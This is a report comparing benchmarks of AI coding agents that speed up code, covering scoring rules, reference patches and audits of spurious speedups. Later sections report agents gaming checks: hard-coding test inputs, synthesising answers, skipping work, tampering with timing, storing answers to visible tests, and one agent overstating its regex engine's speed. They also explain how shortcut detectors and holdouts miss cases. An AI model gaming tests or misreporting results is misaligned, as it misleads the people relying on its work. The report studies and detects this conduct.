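The most likely cause is the reuse of unit tests. Projects keep these tests quick so that developers can run them often, and He and colleagues report an average original running time of 0.28 seconds. A 5% gain on such a test is 14 milliseconds. A change that saves minutes on a table of ten million rows may save almost nothing on a table of ten, where setup takes most of the time. Selection may have made this worse, because when researchers time many thousands of tests, some will appear to improve by luck, and those gains will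 not carry over to a new machine. SWE-Perf's scoring method also makes small gains look smaller, because it reports the largest gain that a statistical test can still support. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the expert patches averaged 10.9% by the same method when He and colleagues built the benchmark.

A weak reference patch can let an agent pass without changing the code. Suppose the expert made a program 1.2× faster. Unchanged code then runs at 83% of the expert's speed (1/1.2) and fails GSO's 95% rule. If the expert's gain shrinks to 1.05× on another machine, unchanged code runs at 95.2% of the expert's speed and passes. Shetty and colleagues found that Opt@K held steady across three machine sizes even though raw speedups varied, because they always timed agent and expert on the same machine. This corrects for differences in overall machine speed, but not for an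 expert patch that gives little or no speedup on a particular machine.

Larger margins and more careful measurement can make references more reliable. In *SWE-Opt*, Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026) collected 102 expert changes to three Python libraries and timed each with several inputs, typically six combinations of size and settings. They repeated each measurement in fresh containers until the estimate settled, and counted a difference only if it was at least twice the noise. By that standard, 93.1% of the expert patches made the code reliably faster. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they did not test different types of processor, so the two results are not directly comparable.

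### How far the scoring rule decides the ranking

At the end of April 2026, eight systems appeared on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards. All used the OpenHands harness, with different language models. Chen and colleagues found that the two leaderboards ranked 9 of the 28 possible pairs of these systems in opposite orders. For example, GPT-5 was seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

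Applying GSO's pass-or-fail rule to the SWE-fficiency results reduced the number of reversed pairs from 9 to 6, while applying SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean to the GSO results raised it from 9 to 11. The scoring method therefore seems to explain some of the disagreement, and differences between the tasks explain the rest. With only eight systems, a change of two or three pairs is weak evidence either way.

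A few tasks largely determine each system's SWE-fficiency score. The score is a harmonic mean of speedup ratios (SR), the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, so each task adds 1/SR to the denominator. Across the eight systems, the ten worst tasks, 2% of the benchmark, made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with an SR of 0.00134 made up 33.6%, and leaving it out would raise the model's score from 0.225 to about 0.34.

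Chen and colleagues then raised the floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so that one bad task could add at most 2 to the denominator. Six of the eight systems changed rank, with Claude Opus 4.5 falling from first to third, and 8 of the 28 pairs changed order. Chen and colleagues offer the 0.5 floor as a sensitivity test. It would make a poor permanent rule because, where the expert achieved 4×, an agent that reached 2× would score the same as one that submitted nothing.

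Leaving failures out causes the opposite distortion. Sarıkayak and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of speedups over only the tasks where a system achieved a detectable gain. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 25.3× and the experts averaged 15.5×, but Claude achieved a detectable gain on only 14.7% of tasks. Sarıkayak and colleagues publish both the average speedup and the share of tasks with a gain, and advise reading them together.

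### When a harsh penalty is right

Chen and colleagues think it is reasonable to penalise severe failures heavily, but they object that a reader cannot tell from one number whether an agent is slightly behind on every task or far behind on a few.

An SR near the floor most likely means that the expert sped the program up several hundred times and the agent missed that speedup or broke a test. The agent could also have made the program far slower, but that is a less likely way to reach 0.00134. In either case, the harmonic mean is the right average for someone who has to wait for all the work to finish. Suppose a nightly job has 498 steps that each take one second with the experts' patches. If an agent matches the experts on every step but one, and that step takes 1,000 seconds, the job takes about 25 minutes instead of eight.

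A heavy penalty also suits an organisation that lets agents change running services with little review, because one severe slowdown can take a service offline and small gains elsewhere do not make up for it. For a hiring manager deciding how often an agent's work can stand in for an engineer's, the median SR or the share of tasks at parity is a more direct measure, and neither depends on how badly the worst ten tasks went.

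### What a reference patch is not

In all these scores, "the expert" is whoever wrote one merged change, and that person may have stopped optimising early. In one SWE-fficiency task, an engineer replaced one line of a pandas function that turns a column into a dictionary, for a 1.38× speedup. GPT-5 mini reached 1.98× by first converting the column to a Python list, which took more code. In a GSO task on reading image files, the engineer added a simple check. OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote the reader to fetch only each frame's essential information instead of decompressing the frame, so the work grew in proportion to the number of frames rather than to its square. By April 2026, at least one of ten public systems had matched or beaten the expert's change on 384 of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that remained after replay.

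An agent's code can beat the reference on one workload without being better in general. A matplotlib engineer made graphics rotation 1.9× faster by simplifying the arithmetic, which helps at every angle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 2.4×, an SR of about 1.3, by storing the result for the last angle used, which helps only when the same angle comes up again.

Reference patches also differ greatly in difficulty, but an agent that matches the expert's speedup gets an SR of 1 whether that speedup was 1.1× or 1,000×. SWE-fficiency probably contains few large redesigns, because these usually need new tests and Ma and colleagues excluded any change that modified tests. Its reference patches edit 49 lines on average.

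The expert scores 1 because the expert's result is divided by itself, so the score does not measure human ability. Every task in the collection comes from an engineer's success, usually on code the engineer had chosen to improve. Ma and colleagues did not ask other engineers to attempt the same tasks from the slow script alone. An engineer who did so would surely miss some of the original engineers' ideas, and missing a single 1,000× speedup while matching the other 497 patches would result in a score of 0.33.

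## Do agents match the expert patch on real codebases?

By April 2026, the strongest agents matched or beat the expert's patch on about half of SWE-fficiency's tasks and about 40% of GSO's. In May 2025, no agent did so on even 5% of GSO's tasks. However, the strongest 2026 agents trailed the expert by a factor of 100 or more on a few tasks, which explains why published scores for a single model can differ widely.

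### GSO since May 2025

Shetty and colleagues first ran GSO on six models in the OpenHands harness. Each agent had three hours per task and up to 20 minutes per step, long enough to rebuild a library written in C. They gave the agent a test script in the prompt and told it to keep the code's behaviour the same and to avoid tuning the code for that script's particular inputs.

Claude 4.0 did best but succeeded on less than 5% of the tasks, while GPT-4o failed on all of them. About 70% of Claude 4.0's patches passed the correctness checks, so on roughly two-thirds of the tasks its patch left the program's results intact but didn't get close to the expert's speed.

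| Results as of | Best system | Tasks at 95% of expert speed or more, out of 102 | Opt@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude 4.0 | 5 or fewer | below 5% |
| Winter 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 26.5% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 41.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 45 | 44.1% |

Progress was slow at first. In the summer, GSO (2025) still ranked OpenAI's o3 first, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 close behind. Scores jumped that winter, when Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to pass 25%. GSO's team noticed that newer models started trying changes earlier and considered more alternatives, while older ones often committed to an early idea and got stuck.

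The July 2026 figure appears in a Stanford collection of per-task results from Shetty and colleagues' benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.6 second at 42.4% and GPT-5.5 third at 40.2%. With only 102 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Claude Opus 4.7's lead over both models could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 5 tasks to 45 is too large for chance to explain.

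Models also seem to do better when they reason more before acting. In the Stanford collection, Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% with reasoning effort set to high and 33.3% without that setting. GPT-5.4 scored 34.8% at its highest setting and 25.7% at the one below. Part of these gaps may be an artefact, because the collection apparently leaves out tasks with no recorded outcome. This raises GPT-5.2's score, for example, from an official 27.5% to 32.2%.

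The collection has no entry for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, so 44% is probably too low for the strongest agents at the end of 2026.

### SWE-fficiency: one model, two very different scores

Ma and colleagues gave 15 models one attempt at each of their 498 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall speedup ratio, 0.225, where 1 means matching the experts. GPT-5 followed at 0.157 and GPT-5.2 at 0.148. Skill at fixing bugs did not carry over to optimisation. GPT-5 mini resolves 62.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing, but scored under 0.04 here. By June 2026 the best score on the benchmark had risen to 0.348, from the Chinese company MiniMax's M3 model.

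When Ma and colleagues timed the same patches again, the scores changed by less than 0.5%, so timing noise doesn't explain the ranking. Luck still might, because a model that tries a task twice may write two quite different patches. Without its single worst task, Opus 4.5 would be almost level with M3, so M3's lead could come from better work on hundreds of tasks or from avoiding one very bad result.

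Chen and colleagues used the individual task results to calculate other summaries for the eight systems that appeared on both leaderboards in April 2026.

| Model | GSO, Opt@1 | SWE-fficiency, official score (harmonic mean SR) | SWE-fficiency, median SR | SWE-fficiency tasks with SR above 1, out of 498 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 | 259 |
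| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.993 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 0.116 | 0.858 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 0.106 | 0.919 | 185 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.497 | 38 |

Claude Opus 4.6's official score suggests that its code runs at less than a sixth of the expert's speed. This seems to contradict its median SR of 1.006 and the fact that its code was faster than the expert's on 258 of the 498 tasks.

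Both figures are correct. If each of the 498 workloads took one second with the expert's patch, running them all in a row would take a little over eight minutes, compared with about 53 minutes with Opus 4.6's patches. Chen and colleagues also tried a floor of 0.5, which is equivalent to cutting off each workload at two seconds, and this reduces the 53 minutes to less than nine. About 45 of the 53 minutes therefore come from workloads that ran past two seconds, where the agent's code had less than half the expert's speed. On the other workloads, Opus 4.6 was roughly level with the experts.

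The median has a different weakness, because an agent gets some credit for doing nothing. The typical expert patch in SWE-fficiency cuts running time by 56%, so unchanged code runs at 44% of the expert's speed and would get a median SR of about 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.497 is barely higher. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 matched the expert's speed on the median task, a much larger improvement over Gemini than the step from 0.5 to 1 suggests.

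The 258 wins include every result with an SR above 1, even by a fraction of a percent. The median is so close to 1 that many of the wins and losses are probably ties that timing noise pushed to one side or the other.

Opus 4.6 also did better against the experts on SWE-fficiency than on GSO, even though GSO counts reaching 95% of the expert's speed as a success. GSO's tasks are probably harder. Their expert patches are longer, more of the work is outside Python, and the agent must pass several tests after seeing only one.

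Which figure to use depends on what one wants to know.

| What one wants to know | Figure to use | Value for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How often can one attempt stand in for the expert's change? | Opt@1 | 41.2% on GSO |
| How fast is the agent's code on a typical task? | Median SR | 1.006 times the expert's speed |
| How often is the agent's code the faster of the two? | Number of tasks with SR above 1 | 258 of 498 |
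| How much longer would all the work take with the agent's patches? | 1 divided by the harmonic mean SR | 6.4 times as long |

The median and the official score rank Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in opposite order. Opus 4.6 beat the expert on 46 more tasks than Opus 4.5 did and is the better choice for a developer who reviews each patch, but Opus 4.5 is better for one who merges every patch without review.

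### What ten systems cover between them

A developer could also run several agents on the same problem and keep the best patch. Chen and colleagues estimated how much this would help by pooling the results of ten public systems. They used only the 450 tasks that had passed every replay, 39 from GSO and 411 from SWE-fficiency.

At least one system matched or beat the expert on 384 of the 450 tasks. Every task had at least one correct patch, and all but one had a correct patch that was faster than the original code. On the 66 tasks where no system matched the expert, the best patch reached a median of 85.3% of the expert's speed in GSO (9 tasks) and 87.9% in SWE-fficiency (57 tasks). It reached at least 90% on 27 of the 57 SWE-fficiency tasks, and any of those above 95% would have counted as a success under GSO's rule. It reached between 10% and 50% on eight, and less than 10% on one.

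Even on these 66 tasks, 451 of the 660 attempts, about two thirds, produced correct code that ran faster than the original. Another 46 were correct but no faster, 160 failed the tests or another check, and 3 did not finish. Agents usually found an improvement but stopped before achieving all of the available speedup.

The figure of 384 overstates what a user would get. No single system came near it. GPT-5.2, which had the most wins, beat the expert on 52% of SWE-fficiency's tasks, while the pool matched or beat the expert on 86% of the stable ones. Picking the fastest of ten patches also favours patches that ran fast by chance. A user would have to choose among the patches themselves. This is easier in SWE-fficiency, where they can run the slow script and the project's own tests on every patch, than in GSO, where most of the tests that decide the result are hidden.

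Repeated attempts by one model also help. Shetty and colleagues compared eight runs of 50 steps with one run of 400 steps, keeping the total number of steps equal. With o4-mini, the eight short runs solved 8.8% of GSO's tasks and the long run solved 2.0%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 11.8% and 5.0%. Those models are old and their scores are low, but the pattern makes sense if an agent tends to settle on one idea early, because a fresh start gives it another chance to choose a better one.

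### Could agents be remembering the expert's patch?

The reference patches are public, and most language models were trained on a lot of public code. An agent that recalled the expert's change to pandas would score an SR of almost exactly 1, and the three best models have medians of about 1. Models that each worked out the obvious fix would get the same result, so the medians alone can't show whether the models recalled the patches.

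Shetty and colleagues argue that a model whose patch is clearly faster than the expert's has shown that it can generalise, since a copy would only tie. Patches that tie with the expert's could still be copies. Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct check in *FORMULACODE*, a benchmark whose tasks date from October 2017 to November 2025. They looked for signs that models had benefited from seeing the expert's solutions in training and found very little effect. However, they tested models from 2025, and newer ones have had more opportunity to train on the same repositories.

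### FormulaCode: many workloads at once

SWE-fficiency times one script per task, so a patch can score well even if it slows down other uses of the same library. FormulaCode addresses this by using projects whose developers already keep a collection of timing programs. Sehgal and colleagues started from 105,074 merged pull requests and ended with 957 tasks from 70 scientific Python projects. Each task has about 265 of these workloads on average, and the agent gets them with a description of the slowdown. The agent's score is the geometric mean of the speedups over all the workloads, and any workload for which the patch fails the correctness tests counts as unchanged.

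Scores on this scale look small. A patch that makes 10 of 265 workloads ten times faster and leaves the others unchanged has a geometric mean speedup of only about 1.09×. The experts averaged 1.104× on the 108 tasks that Sehgal and colleagues used for testing.

An agent's "advantage" is its speedup minus the expert's, so 0 means parity and a negative number means the expert did better. The study ran four models in two harnesses, OpenHands and Terminus 2.

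| Harness and model | Speedup | Advantage over the expert |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.054× | −0.011 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 1.083× | −0.021 |
| OpenHands, Qwen 3 Coder | 1.035× | −0.030 |
| Terminus 2, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.099× | −0.041 |
| Terminus 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.096× | −0.043 |
| Terminus 2, Qwen 3 Coder | 1.068× | −0.045 |
| Terminus 2, GPT-5 | 1.059× | −0.050 |
| Human expert | 1.104× | 0 |

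Every combination made the code faster but trailed the expert. The ranking again depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus 2 had 95% of the expert's average gain but came fourth by advantage. Sehgal and colleagues attribute this to a few easy tasks with very large gains. These raise an agent's average speedup a lot but add little to its advantage, because the expert usually did well on them too.

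Sehgal and colleagues also found that agents handled conflicts between workloads worse than the experts did, and that they were better at improving single functions than larger parts of a codebase. The first finding fits the reasoning behind the benchmark, since optimising for one script never involves such conflicts. But the models they tested have since been far surpassed. Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 4% of GSO's tasks, against 44% for Claude Opus 4.7. An agent with ten times the success rate on GSO might well have a positive advantage on FormulaCode. Running FormulaCode with current models would be one of the more useful experiments in this area, because a good result would be hard to explain by patches that suit only one script.

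### SWE-Perf

SWE-Perf (He et al., July 2025) reports the widest gap between experts and agents, but it is the weakest evidence. On average, the experts cut running time by 10.85%, and the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, cut it by 2.26%. That agent could edit anything in the project, and its patches passed the tests on 78% of tasks.

In a much easier version of the task, He and colleagues gave ten models the functions that the expert had changed, along with the files containing them, and asked for a patch. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 1.76%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 1.24%, about half of what it achieved in OpenHands, where it had to find the right place itself but could run the code and try again. That suggests that trying things out helped more than knowing where to look. In Agentless, a harness that takes the model through a fixed series of stages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached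 only 0.41% on the full project.

These differences are all only a percentage point or two on very short tests, and the typical expert gain nearly disappeared when Chen and colleagues replayed the patches. SWE-Perf's results fairly show how little the models of mid-2025 could do, but they don't reliably measure the gap between models and experts, either then or now.

### Searching with many agents

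If eight short runs beat one long one, thousands might do better still, but each candidate needs testing, and thorough performance tests are slow. Google's DuoDiscover, a system of cooperating agents published in October 2026, addresses this by having the agents build their own quick tests. *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (Kon, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and applies it to a problem where testing is especially slow.

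In DuoDiscover, an orchestrator agent sets goals and starts several worker agents, each with a private copy of the code. A worker edits the code and also writes a "yardstick", a small program that estimates within seconds or minutes how good a new version is. The worker discards ideas that do badly on its yardstick and submits the rest for a slower, more reliable evaluation. The orchestrator uses those results to decide what to try next, and can merge two workers' designs. DuoDiscover normally treats any gain below about 1% as noise.

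Kon and colleagues had agents design a prefetcher, the part of a processor that guesses which data a program will need next and loads it into the cache early. The agents wrote their designs in C++ and tested them in a simulator, where the full evaluation of one design takes more than 25 hours. Over about 13 days, the workers screened some 19,800 candidates on their own measures. Of these, 1,521 went on to a medium-sized test of two to four hours, and only 22 to the full evaluation. The full evaluation used 131 program recordings that the agents had access to and 479 that they had never had access to, so a design that suited only the known programs would have done badly.

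The agents' best design made programs run 9.2% faster than the standard prefetcher did. The human design that had won an international competition on the same problem earlier in 2026 made them 3.5% faster. Programs therefore ran about 5.5% faster with the agents' design than with the competition winner (1.092 / 1.035 ≈ 1.055).

Beating a competition-winning design is harder than beating an ordinary merged patch, so this result is stronger than a win on SWE-fficiency. However, the agents had a computing cluster for 13 days and started after the human design was public, and Kon and colleagues do not compare how much effort went into each design. A prefetcher is also a self-contained design with an exact simulator, whereas an engineer working on pandas has to fit a change into code that thousands of people depend on.

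The 9.2% is a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to slow results than SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean. A team that reports a search system's speed as a multiple of expert speed therefore has to say which mean it used before anyone can compare the figure with 0.225 or 0.348. It should also report how many candidates the system tried, since Ma and colleagues allowed one attempt per task.

### Gemini 4 on a working project

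Results for the newest models come from their makers' own projects, without an expert patch for comparison. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) let the model run unattended for 11 hours on Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building AI agents. The project has about 205,000 lines of code in nearly 800 files, and almost 17,000 unit tests.

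The model had to find the slow parts itself, while GSO and SWE-fficiency provide a slow script to start from. The run cut the time to prepare a long session in memory by about 40% and made the package load 21% faster from a cold start. Google's engineers accepted two of the optimisations and rejected four in review.

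## How much of a reported speedup is genuine?

Most speedups that pass a strict benchmark seem to be real. On GSO, which requires agents to reach 95% of the expert's speed, they pass by taking shortcuts on only 1–5% of tasks. Much less of a reported speedup may be real when an agent spends weeks raising one visible score. One such agent reported that its text-search engine was 1.4× faster than a leading one, but it was ten times slower on searches outside the benchmark.

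### Four things a speedup can be

| | On the measured workload | On other inputs | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General speedup | Faster | Faster on most of them | Correct |
| Narrow speedup | Faster | Faster only on one kind of input, which users do have | Correct |
| Shortcut | Faster | No faster, and sometimes much slower | Sometimes wrong |
| Measurement artefact | Seems faster | Unchanged | Correct |

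Maintainers routinely accept speedups that help only some inputs. They merged the NumPy change that favours small arrays and the pandas change that favours long tables, although both made other inputs slightly slower. Ma and colleagues cite another NumPy change that did not speed up larger workloads, which maintainers accepted because users kept running into the slow case it fixed. SWE-fficiency therefore allows patches that treat inputs differently according to their size or data type.

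The patch alone often doesn't show whether a speedup is narrow or a shortcut. One agent sped up matplotlib's rotation by storing the result for the last angle, which helps only if people often rotate many objects by the same angle. Maintainers usually know whether they do, but an agent that has only one slow script has to guess.

Ma and colleagues found that some agents hard-coded the test's array shapes, data types or index structure into the library, so a small change to the input would remove the speedup. One agent replaced NumPy's function for generating number ranges, which broke other code that relied on it. Ma and colleagues describe these patches but don't count them, so nobody knows how much the patches inflate SWE-fficiency scores.

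Measurement error can produce a false speedup even when the agent behaves well. Suppose an agent tries 50 versions of a function, all exactly as fast as the original, and its timings vary with a standard deviation of 2%. The quickest of the 50 will look about 4.5% faster by luck. If the agent reports that time, it reports a speedup that doesn't exist. Timing that version again from scratch would reveal this.

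### What an audit found on PERFOPT-Bench

Cui and colleagues designed PERFOPT-Bench, published in July 2026, to separate real speedups from spurious ones. The tasks are C programs that work correctly but contain deliberate inefficiencies. They range from an embedded database to a climate model, and the typical one has about 15,000 lines. The study's summary mentions seven tasks, but the results cover twelve. Each agent gets the source code, a report of the performance problem and the measure to improve, but not the target speedup, the intended method or the inputs used in the final check.

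A hidden evaluator then compiles the original and the new version, runs correctness tests that the agent has not seen, and times both versions repeatedly. A patch that passes these checks counts only after the agent's recorded steps have been audited for shortcuts. One performance expert judged the suspicious cases.

Cui and colleagues tested seven stacks, each pairing a model with a harness. Five used OpenCode, and the other two used Claude Code and Codex. The audit found seven shortcuts among the 84 combinations of stack and task, about 8%. Six came from GPT-5.5 and one from Kimi K2.6.

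Four of the seven cases were "answer synthesis", in which the program produces the expected output without doing the work that should lead to it. Two were "semantic bypass", in which a function skips part of what it is meant to do. A function that should visit every item in a list might use a stored total instead. The last case, like a few on GSO and SWE-fficiency, involved tampering with the measurement.

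Cui and colleagues recorded three inflated speedups, of 107.9×, 110× and 492.8×. They discarded the result that came from tampering and reran the other six tasks with a stricter task description, which gave verified speedups of 13.1×, 11.9×, 10.3×, 1.2×, 1.1× and 1.0×. In three of those six tasks, the agent had taken a shortcut when it could have made the program more than ten times faster without one. In the other three, it had found almost no real improvement.

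One inflated result can distort an average over many tasks. Replacing even the best verified figure, 13.1×, with 492.8× raises the geometric mean of twelve tasks by 35%.

The ranking also depends on how rejected results are counted. Cui and colleagues leave them out of the average, while in the last column below, each one counts as no speedup.

| Model in OpenCode | Valid results out of 12 | Geometric mean of valid results | Geometric mean if a missing result counts as 1× |
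|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 9.9× | 6.8× |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 9.2× | 7.7× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 7.4× | 7.4× |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12 | 5.7× | 5.7× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 | 3.1× | 3.1× |

GLM-5.1 drops from first to third. Its two missing results were on tasks where no other model in OpenCode did much better than 2×, so leaving them out raised its average. Counting a missing result as 1× gives a fairer estimate of what an agent will deliver, because a rejected patch doesn't speed up the program.

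Each stack attempted each task only once, so a second run could change the order of models that are this close. The number of shortcuts is probably a minimum, since the audit did not examine every run in full. Cui and colleagues also gave an agent's written summary to a fresh session, which improved the result in all eight trials, by factors of 1.02 to 2.48. But the second session added time, and they did not test whether one longer session would have done as well.

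### How GSO adjusts its scores

GSO's detector uses a language model to audit agents' patches for shortcuts, as *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) explains. For each patch, the detector assembles a file containing the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short list of criteria for telling an improvement from a shortcut. GPT-5 reads the file several times independently and gives a verdict each time. The majority decides, and the share of verdicts in the majority serves as a confidence score. If four of five verdicts call the patch a shortcut, the confidence is 0.8.

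This score measures how consistent GPT-5 is, which may differ from how accurate it is. The same model reads the same file every time, so if it misunderstands the patch once, it will probably do so again. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand, which would expose false alarms but not shortcuts the detector missed. They give no error rate for either.

The detector flagged 30% of an average model's attempts as shortcuts. Shortcuts that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of an average model's attempts and 30% of those by OpenAI's o3. Only 1–5% of attempts, or roughly one to five of the 102 tasks, were shortcuts that also reached 95% of the expert's speed, as GSO requires. Most shortcuts were too crude to speed up all of the hidden tests.

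The adjusted scores are therefore only a few points below the raw ones, but in late 2025 that was enough to move o3 from second place to sixth, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth. Models then solved so few tasks that losing two or three mattered a lot. It would matter less now. If five of Claude Opus 4.6's 42 successes were shortcuts, it would still have solved 37, or 36% of all tasks. But Shetty and Jain measured models from 2025, and later ones may use shortcuts at a different rate.

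Three of the patches they describe differ in how bad they are:

- Pydantic is a Python library for checking data. It recorded where each new data type came from, and this was slow. A Gemini model removed the recording altogether. Creating types became almost instant, but users could no longer save some of their objects to disk.
- Hugging Face's Datasets library can fetch rows about 100 times faster when they are next to each other. The expert's code checks the whole list of row numbers once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked only the first, middle and last. Asked for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, its version returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.
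- NumPy's exponential function was slow for half-precision numbers, a compact format with only 65,536 possible values. GPT-5 calculated all 65,536 answers in advance and looked them up.

The first two give wrong results and deserve rejection. GPT-5's is harder to judge, because the table covers every half-precision number. Shetty and Jain reject it because it speeds up only the default way of calling the function and drops some of the original's other features, whereas the expert improved the built-in function itself. GPT-5's change looks more like a badly engineered narrow speedup than a trick, and Shetty and Jain acknowledge that genuine speedups and tricks can be surprisingly hard to tell apart.

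### A regex engine that learned its benchmark

In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Dan Luu describes how he had GPT-5.6 Sol work in a loop for a month, with almost no supervision, to build and improve FRE, a regular expression (regex) engine. A regex is a pattern for searching text, such as "any word that ends in -ing". The agent could test its work on rebar, a fairly comprehensive public benchmark suite, but Luu told it not to overfit, meaning not to tune the engine to the benchmark's particular searches.

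After about two weeks, FRE roughly matched Rust's regex library, which Luu regards as the fastest general-purpose engine. After two more weeks, the agent reported that FRE was 1.4× faster. Luu then tested FRE on a holdout workload, the benchmarks for the search tool ripgrep. It was 10× slower than Rust's library, and some searches took so long that he gave up waiting.

Next he told the agent that a holdout existed and that he would judge FRE on it. He did not show it the holdout.

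| Stage | Speed against Rust's library on rebar | Speed against Rust's library on the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| After a month, with an instruction not to overfit | 1.4× faster, according to the agent | 10× slower, with some searches unfinished |
| After the agent learned of the holdout | 1.5× slower, once Luu corrected the timing | 2.4× slower |
| After a few more hours | 1.28× faster according to the agent, 1.4× slower once Luu had removed shortcuts | Not reported |
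| After another night | 1.5× faster according to the agent, not checked | Not reported |

The original 1.4× figure was wrong even on rebar, because the agent had not run the benchmark in the standard way. In a later round, Luu found a search that returned the number of matches without reading the text. He spent only a minute or two on each check and found something wrong every time, so there were probably more problems.

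The agent had an instruction not to overfit the whole time, but it overfitted anyway. GSO's prompt, which the research group Epoch AI reproduces in its description of the benchmark, contains a similar instruction, and GSO's agents still tuned their code to the test they could see. A likely reason is that such an instruction doesn't change the score. An agent in a loop keeps any change that raises the score it can see, and either a better engine or a better fit to rebar could raise the rebar score. Once the agent knew there was a second test with unknown contents, the safest way to do well was to make the engine faster in general.

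This was one experiment without a control, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra time the agent had after Luu mentioned the holdout. Luu wrote the post quickly, warns that its numbers are less reliable than usual, and says he has not tried enough cases to know whether the trick works in general. The stricter task description on PERFOPT-Bench also included a warning that the final check might use a different benchmark, but it prohibited specific shortcuts too, so the effect of the warning itself is unknown.

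The same engine later produced a modest gain that counts as an honest narrow speedup by the definitions above. In his follow-up, Luu had the agent connect one of FRE's modes, which is slow to prepare but fast to run, to ripgrep so that it would take over partway through a long search. On a representative held-out sample of his own past searches, the gain was about 7%. He expects short searches to get slower but doesn't mind, since he cares about the long ones.

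### Why a longer search can make things worse

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect across many runs. In one experiment, agents had 100 steps to speed up each of 43 GPU kernels, small routines that AI models call constantly. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran alone. Zhao and colleagues then put the kernel into a full training run, hidden from the agents, and timed the run.

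In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster on its own but the training run did not. As the search went on, the gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure and the share that improved on the real one also widened, from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

Zhao and colleagues call all these cases reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its score without achieving the goal. That label is too broad, because some of the 73.8% must be genuine improvements to routines that barely affected the total training time. By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 5% of training time makes the whole run at most 1.03× faster, a gain that timing noise could hide. The result is the same for someone paying for the training run, but those agents needed to choose better targets, not to be policed more closely.

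This explanation doesn't fit one case from the main SpecBench tasks, which ask agents to build whole programs. An agent asked to write a C compiler produced a genuine one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible tests, which passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

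### What each defence misses

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden inputs | Stored answers to the visible test | Rare inputs that the hidden tests don't include either |
| Holdout workload | Code tuned to the public benchmark | Uses that neither benchmark represents |
| Equivalence checks (does the new code give the same answers?) | Wrong answers on tested behaviour | Features and invalid inputs that no test covers |
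| Repeated timing | Lucky runs | Shortcuts, which are fast every time |
| Review | Skipped work and code that maintainers would not want | Whatever the reviewer lacks the time or knowledge to notice |

Hidden inputs are least effective when a program picks them at random. If a test draws row numbers at random from a table of a million rows, the chance that the middle and last ones match the values Claude Sonnet 4.5's three-row check looks for is about one in a trillion, so the test would almost never expose the error. But a user who swaps two neighbouring rows in an otherwise ordered list can trigger it immediately. To catch it, someone has to think about how the code could fail and write a test for that.

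A holdout has to resemble real use, so designing one takes knowledge of the field. Luu does not know regex engines well and did not trust a language model to design a holdout. The first few benchmarks he found were already part of rebar, and he thought some of ripgrep's benchmarks made little sense. On the ones that seemed to matter, FRE was 4× slower rather than 2.4×. A holdout also loses its value if the agent keeps receiving its score, because it then becomes another benchmark to fit.

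Showing the agent more of the tests only sometimes narrows the gap between its pass rates on visible and hidden tests. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

Equivalence checks catch many bad patches. In SWE-fficiency, the typical task has 7,723 existing tests that run the code the expert changed, and they rejected 9% of Claude Opus 4.5's patches and 45% of GPT-5 mini's. But tests usually check that a program accepts valid inputs, and much less often that it rejects invalid ones. For example, a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passes a standard suite of more than 900 programs, but Zhao and colleagues found that it also accepts invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. An optimiser could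 unintentionally exploit the same gap in testing, since removing a validity check makes a program faster without failing any test that uses valid inputs.

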